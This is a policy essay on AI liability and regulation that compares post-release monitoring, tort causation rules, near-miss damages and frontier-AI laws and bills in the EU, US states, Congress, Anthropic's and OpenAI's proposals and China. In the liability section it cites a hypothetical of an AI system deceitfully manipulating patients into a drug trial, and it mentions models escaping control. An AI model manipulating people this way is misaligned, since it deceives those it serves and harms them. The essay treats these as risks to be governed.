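*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concluded that researchers had documented harms such as dependence in some groups of users but had not measured the effect on whole populations. On this evidence, neither a critic nor a developer could show whether years of chatbot use harm the average person.

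### Ways of watching for harm after release

Since nobody can settle such a question before release, a rule has to say who keeps looking afterwards and what happens in the meantime.

| Tool | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline survey | A record of people before the product reaches them | It has to start before anyone knows what to look for |
| Access to usage data | A record of who used the product, and how much | It shows exposure but not harm, and risks people's privacy |
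| Duty to monitor | Somebody who has to look | The developer may look in the wrong places |
| Permission that expires | An end to sales unless the developer makes its case again | The deadline may come before the evidence does |
| Trigger agreed in advance | A known response to a known finding | It misses harms that nobody listed |

It is too late for baseline surveys of chatbots in general, but not of some new uses. For example, before a company starts selling a talking toy nationwide, researchers could survey several thousand children and then follow them as some get the toy and others don't.

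Usage data would be most useful if the developer also introduced new features to randomly chosen users first. Online companies already do this to find out what their customers like. If a developer gave a chatbot's long-term memory to a random half of its users for six months, and researchers surveyed both halves, they would have the unexposed group that researchers studying lead never found. The other half would only have to wait six months for the feature. The surveys would still miss effects that take longer than that to appear.

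A duty to monitor has to specify which outcomes the developer must measure. User complaints are not enough, because loneliness is common and few people would blame a chatbot for it, just as few Vioxx patients would have blamed a painkiller for a heart attack. The developer should also have to give independent researchers the underlying data. Otherwise, it could choose whichever measure made its product look best.

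Surveys, usage data and monitoring don't stop sales, even when they find harm. A permission to sell that expired after two years would have given Ethyl a strong reason to make sure the follow-up studies experts recommended in 1926 took place.

For AI, the permission should probably apply to a service, such as a chatbot for children, rather than a particular model, because the same children might use one model after another for a decade. Renewal should depend on whether the developer did the required research and what the early results were. Requiring proof of no harm would in effect ban the service when its permission expired, because a two-year study can't rule out a harm that takes ten years to appear.

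A trigger has to specify the outcome, the size of the change and the response. For instance, a regulator could require a developer to switch off a feature for children if those who had it became at least a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier than a randomly chosen group without it. Specifying the outcome matters because if researchers check ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

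The essay on forever chemicals describes how, in 1983, a US National Academy of Sciences committee advised agencies to assess how large a risk is separately from deciding what to do about it, because officials may otherwise adjust the science to suit the policy. But the science itself often rests on presumptions. When researchers have data only on high doses, they can assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose or that it vanishes below some threshold, as Robert Kehoe assumed for lead. The resulting estimates may differ by orders of magnitude. If five hours a day with a chatbot turned out to harm teenagers, someone would have to decide what to presume about one hour until better data arrived.

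### Proving causation in court

Courts usually require an injured person to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. People often fail to show this when an illness has many causes.

If 10% of people suffer from depression anyway and a product raises this to 13%, then 130 of every 1,000 users will be depressed, 30 of them because of the product. For any one of the 130, the chance that the product caused their depression is 30 in 130, or 23%. Courts usually require a chance above 50%, so all 130 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 30 cases it caused. If the product instead raised the rate to 21%, the chance would be just over half, so all 210 depressed users could win, including the 100 who would have been depressed anyway. A court could avoid both errors by making the company pay each person a share of the damages equal to the probability that the product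 caused their depression, but that is not the usual rule.

Many of the first lawsuits over chatbots concern severe harm to identifiable people, and even in these cases the parties dispute causation. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, claims that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI has responded that it took reasonable precautions and that he already had a mental illness.

Some victims may not know that AI was involved. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank password. They add that cases can take years or decades to reach judgment.

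American courts have sometimes relaxed the rules. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't show whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would have to pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took.

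Market-share liability solves the problem of not knowing which company was responsible, but plaintiffs must still show that the product caused the harm. This is harder for chatbots than it was for DES, because researchers had linked DES to a cancer that is extremely rare in young women, whereas depression and loneliness are common. The DES manufacturers had also all sold the same drug, while chatbots differ. However, if somebody had used several chatbots for ten years, courts might be able to use the logs to divide the damages by the hours she had spent with each, which would be fairer than dividing them by national sales.

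In many AI cases, the victim will also have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. They did so in asbestos cases, because otherwise most victims with cancer would have had little chance of winning against any manufacturer.

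Ramakrishnan also wants courts to treat an obvious malfunction, such as a model encouraging suicide, as enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury. The victim would then not need an expert witness, who may be hard to find because so many experts have ties to the AI companies. This would help in flagrant cases, but it would do little for someone harmed gradually over five years by a chatbot that was pleasant to her every day, because she would have no obvious malfunction to show the court.

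### Europe's new presumptions

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than most American courts. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim doesn't have to prove negligence, but still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes each of these easier to prove.

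| If the victim shows | The court |
|---|---|
| A plausible claim | Can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds |
| That the company failed to disclose it | Presumes a defect |
| A breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or an obvious malfunction in normal use | Presumes a defect |
| A defect, and damage of the kind that such a defect typically causes | Presumes that the defect caused the damage |
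| That technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but that a defect or a causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions suit AI well because the developer usually holds the evidence and now weakens its own case by hiding it. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that never studied its users' mental health has little to disclose.

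The directive would also miss most diffuse harm. It covers psychological harm only if a doctor would recognise it as a medical condition, which excludes ordinary loneliness and weaker study skills. If there is a 23% chance that the product caused a user's depression, she would probably struggle to show that a causal link was "likely". For late harms, the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Companies can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may not be hard when little research has been done. Member states can restrict this defence.

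The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Victims of harms that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination by a hiring program, must therefore rely mainly on other EU rules and national law.

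### When the developer could not pay

Liability has the opposite problem with catastrophes, which are easy to notice but too large to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so making it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason, because a jury might excuse a company that chose the safer release.

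In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. His example is a system that manipulates patients into joining a drug trial because it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. The harm to those patients would be limited, but the same deceit by a more capable system might be disastrous.

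Charging developers in advance for a catastrophe works only if near misses are common. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to divide that sum by the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses, a developer would owe $1 billion for each, which a large company could pay. With ten, it would owe $100 billion for each, and a developer worth $50 billion would again go bankrupt. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to consider requiring approval before models are released, as the FDA does for drugs.

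To set damages for near misses, courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, so damages could vary as widely as experts' estimates of AI risk do. Large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses.

This last problem affects liability in general, because a company's own findings can help people sue it. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer might even prefer the riskier option of publishing a model for anyone to download, because it would then have no logs linking the model to a cyberattack. One of his remedies is to make developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for a harm or to hire independent investigators. Failing to investigate would then cost developers more, but only after somebody had been hurt and had won in court.

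Weil's proposal also does not help with diffuse harms. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI systems interfering in an election, and thinks such problems need other tools.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that liability was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone was harmed.

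## Where current AI laws and bills place the burden

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had rules for the most capable AI models, and members of Congress were considering rival proposals for a federal law. Most of the rules require developers to write a safety plan, test their models and report accidents, but they differ in who loses when the evidence is incomplete.

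Where a rule places the burden depends on who must show what, to whom, how strongly, and what happens to the model if nobody shows it. Rules often don't specify the last of these. The model then stays on sale, because a company may generally do whatever no law forbids, and an official who wants to stop the sale has to find a legal power and justify using it. A clause stating that a developer "shall publish" its test results is therefore much weaker than one stating that it "may not deploy" the model until somebody has accepted them.

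### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore "systemic risk", if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and can argue that its model is an exception. The arguments have to be "sufficiently substantiated", and if they don't persuade the Commission, the model keeps its classification. Below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can still classify a model as having systemic risk but has to justify this using criteria in the Act, such as the model's abilities and its number of users.

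This is a sensible use of a presumption, because operations are fairly easy to count and the developer knows most about what the model can do. A developer that fails to rebut it can still sell the model but takes on extra duties. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027, a deadline much like those Europe set for old chemicals. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

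The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into something close to a safety case. A company that signs it agrees to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and to send its reasons to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

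In the EU, the developer has to show that a model's risks are acceptable, but it decides what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model goes on sale. If the Commission later wants the model restricted or withdrawn, it has to justify that itself, although it can first demand documents and access to the model.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, companies must also look for other risks, including to public health and fundamental rights, but a developer that doesn't think of a slow harm such as loneliness may never study it. A company that makes a small change to someone else's model may also avoid these duties, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat it as the developer of a new model only if the change used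 more than a third as much computing power as the original training. The retraining that made language models warmer and less accurate would normally need far less than that.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must publish its assessment of those risks before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

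SB 53 does not require anyone to show that a model is safe, and it does not let officials stop a release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but has to prove that the company broke a duty, for instance by ignoring its own plan. That is harder to prove when the plan is vague. The law places its strictest burden of proof on developers in whistleblower cases. If a whistleblower shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

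New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would not have needed approval to release a model, and the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and base the text on California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

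Illinois's SB 315 is a third such law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the three a "meaningful consensus" and recommends that federal law require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, among other measures.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. That definition would exclude the harm from leaded petrol, or from a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides, because neither came from a single incident.

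### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Federal policy was much stricter in practice than on paper. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so a developer that declined the review could still release its model.

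Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

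Export controls put an unusual burden on the exporter, which may not ship a product that requires a licence until the government grants one. The main export control statute also exempts these decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. The government can therefore stop a model without persuading a judge that it is dangerous, and the developer has no published standard to meet. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

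This is the quickest way to stop a dangerous model, and it may one day prove useful. It is also easy to abuse, since outsiders can't tell whether the government is acting because a model is dangerous or because the company has annoyed it. Anthropic responded that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. The three main proposals for a federal law differ mostly in how much they would let the government do before it has proved its case.

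### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the three is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* was still not law in early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

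The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's AI spending and revenue. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by the time it is released. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

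At least every six months, this verifier would check whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk from models it used only internally. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. This test resembles the threshold formula and also permits a high risk when the expected benefits are large. A model expected to bring $200 billion of benefits could carry almost a 20% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and still pass. The definition also doesn't depend on who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

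The verifier has to judge the risk, but the bill doesn't specify who loses if the verifier can't reach a conclusion. The verifier must describe anything that limited its assessment and can recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do. Federal regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but a poor or inconclusive assessment would not by itself keep a model off the market.

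The verifier bears a burden of proof if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. It loses its licence unless it can show that it spotted the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and was ignored. That gives it a good reason to report its doubts. But the developer chooses which licensed verifier to hire, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

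The strongest part of the bill is a two-stage emergency order. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's sale, internal use or further development if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The bill's definition of a catastrophe is close to California's.

First, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence"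 supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts.

To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary would need a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the court could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit applied much the same lenient test in 1976 when it upheld the limits on lead in petrol. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

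The government would therefore have the burden of proof, but the default would favour caution for the first few weeks. Weak evidence is enough to justify a short suspension. If a one-year pause costs $10 billion, as in the invented example used for the threshold formula, 45 days cost about $1.2 billion. For a $1 trillion harm, that cost is justified if the chance of harm is above roughly 0.12%. Suspending a model that businesses already rely on would cost more than delaying a new one, but the threshold would still be low. Because the order expires automatically, the government also has to keep justifying it.

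The bill does not define "adequate evidence," and the hearing officer would work for the Secretary, who would in effect be judging the Secretary's own case. The developer could not go to court before a final order unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could probably keep its best model off the market for six weeks without convincing anyone independent. In exchange, the bill would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June withdrawal, but in a future case the government could say it was acting on other grounds.

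Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also objected to an earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan had circulated in June. The group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. DLA Piper's *US Federal* warned that the earlier draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers.

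The July bill would override a narrower set of state rules, but without the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the override clause matches what the bill itself would regulate, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. States could no longer add duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent checks or incident reports. They would keep their laws on children, consumer protection and civil rights, which matter more for diffuse harms.

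Two details of the bill's timing look like drafting mistakes. The override would take effect immediately, but developers would not have to publish a federal safety plan until a year after the bill became law, so for a time neither the states nor the federal government might be able to demand one. And if the Commerce Department took the full 180 days it has to write the licensing rules, no company would need a verifier for at least a year and a half.

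The other problem is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and cover a model below it on other grounds.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic argued in June for stronger government powers, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The 37-page draft, dated 29 September, had an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. No member of Congress had introduced it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted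 a company spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

In some ways the draft is broader than the FRONTIER Act. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and outside evaluators would check the largest developers' models every 180 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also credits the draft with better provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that speeds up AI research.

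The argument over Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill was mostly about how the government could stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

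The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. In the threshold formula, the judge would have to weigh the harm from a false alarm but not the harm from a missed danger. A judge would probably consider the danger anyway, since the department would have to prove it, but the developer could argue that only the harms listed in the statute count.

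Suppose an evaluator finds good but incomplete evidence that a model on sale can guide an amateur through making a virus. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model the same day and would then have about six weeks to produce adequate evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until the department persuaded a judge, and the developer could argue that nobody had shown that an attack was imminent. With evidence like that from the trial of 153 novices, the department would very likely lose.

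Hashim argued that the draft might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would override much the same state laws that the FRONTIER Act would. It also set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not set such standards, or say what counts as a safe model, without a new law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, the federal rules should at least be able to change over time.

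Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement. Cimino said that the draft put Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared that power with emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals. But he accepted that a standard of proof the government could never meet in a real emergency would defeat the purpose.

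Cimino's comparison is partly right, because when American workplace inspectors find an imminent danger, their department also has to seek a court order. Mowshowitz objects that a judge can grant that order immediately, without hearing from the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue its case afterwards, especially because its only information from inside the company may come from an evaluator the developer chose.

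On this point Mowshowitz has the better argument, but Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable. The government had just forced the company to withdraw two models, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Anthropic seems to have designed its draft to prevent a repeat of the June withdrawal. A judge could guard against abuse just as well after a short suspension as before one, provided the developer got a hearing within days. That would improve on both bills, since the FRONTIER Act keeps the developer out of court for up to 45 days and Anthropic's draft leaves the model on sale until the court has ruled.

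It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the Commerce Department could lose in court and then use export controls anyway.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion on the grounds that California uses them, but said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He offered only to continue discussing the burden of proof. Mowshowitz called the concession on state laws better than nothing but unacceptable,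 because the federal standard that would replace those laws was too weak.

### OpenAI's review without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same day as the executive order. The blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

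The deadline resembles the automatic approval of new drugs under the 1938 Act, but the review is weaker because the FDA could refuse a drug before the deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, even if the centre found that a model was extremely dangerous, the developer could lawfully release it as long as it published the finding and a reply. The developer has to supply evidence and explain itself, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe.

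OpenAI gives two reasons for this. The first is that the centre would be taking on a difficult job with little experience, so it should build its skills before it gets more responsibility. The second is that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". The first is a good reason for starting slowly, but it doesn't explain why the centre should never be able to block a release. The second concerns who tests the model, and a government could listen to many testers and still make the decision itself. The blueprint says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every release to the company that built the model.

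A public warning would still have some effect, because a developer that ignored it would find it much harder to defend itself in court if somebody was hurt, and OpenAI says companies should not get blanket protection from liability. The blueprint also reverses the default for federal agencies, which could not use a frontier system on government devices until it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government business would therefore have a strong reason to complete one.

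OpenAI's plan covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and AI that improves AI. Like the other two proposals, it would override state laws on those risks but leave the protection of young people to the states. None of the three would require developers to study slow or diffuse harms.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic risks. Both plans may matter more from January 2027, after the party's victories in the midterm elections. Like the EU's Product Liability Directive, the House draft is meant to help people who have already been harmed.

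### China's filing before release

China comes closest to premarket approval. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. This is officially a filing rather than a licence, but in practice the authorities can decline to accept it, and a chatbot can't lawfully launch to the public without an accepted filing.

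A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the company has to prove. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. This limit on unnecessary refusals is useful, and most Western rules lack one. The standard gives developers a clear target, but it is suited to common failures, since a model that gave unacceptable answers to one question in 20 would usually pass.

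The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern what the model says, including content that challenges the state, discriminates or breaches someone's rights. The standard shows that a government can make companies carry the burden of proof and still have a large AI industry. But much of that burden is proving that the model won't embarrass the government, which a democracy should not require. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model used only inside a laboratory.

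### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must show what | If nobody shows it | Main harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Developer shows that risks are acceptable by its own limits; Commission must justify a withdrawal | On sale | Slow harms that the developer doesn't identify; most small modifications |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027; Illinois's enacted | Developer publishes its plans and results; state must prove a violation | On sale | Harm spread over many incidents |
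| June 2026 executive order | In force | Developer may volunteer for a review | On sale | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | In force | Developer needs the government's permission | Withdrawn | Harms unrelated to national security or foreign policy |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not enacted | Commerce must show adequate evidence, but can suspend first | Suspension lapses within 45 days | Harm spread over many incidents |
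| Anthropic's draft | Never introduced; Anthropic has promised changes | Commerce must persuade a court before any suspension | On sale | Harm spread over many incidents; catastrophes that are not imminent |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Developer submits to a review and publishes its reply | On sale | Everything outside a few severe risks |
| China's filing rules | In force | Developer shows that the service passes set tests | Not offered to the public | Internal use; most catastrophic risks |
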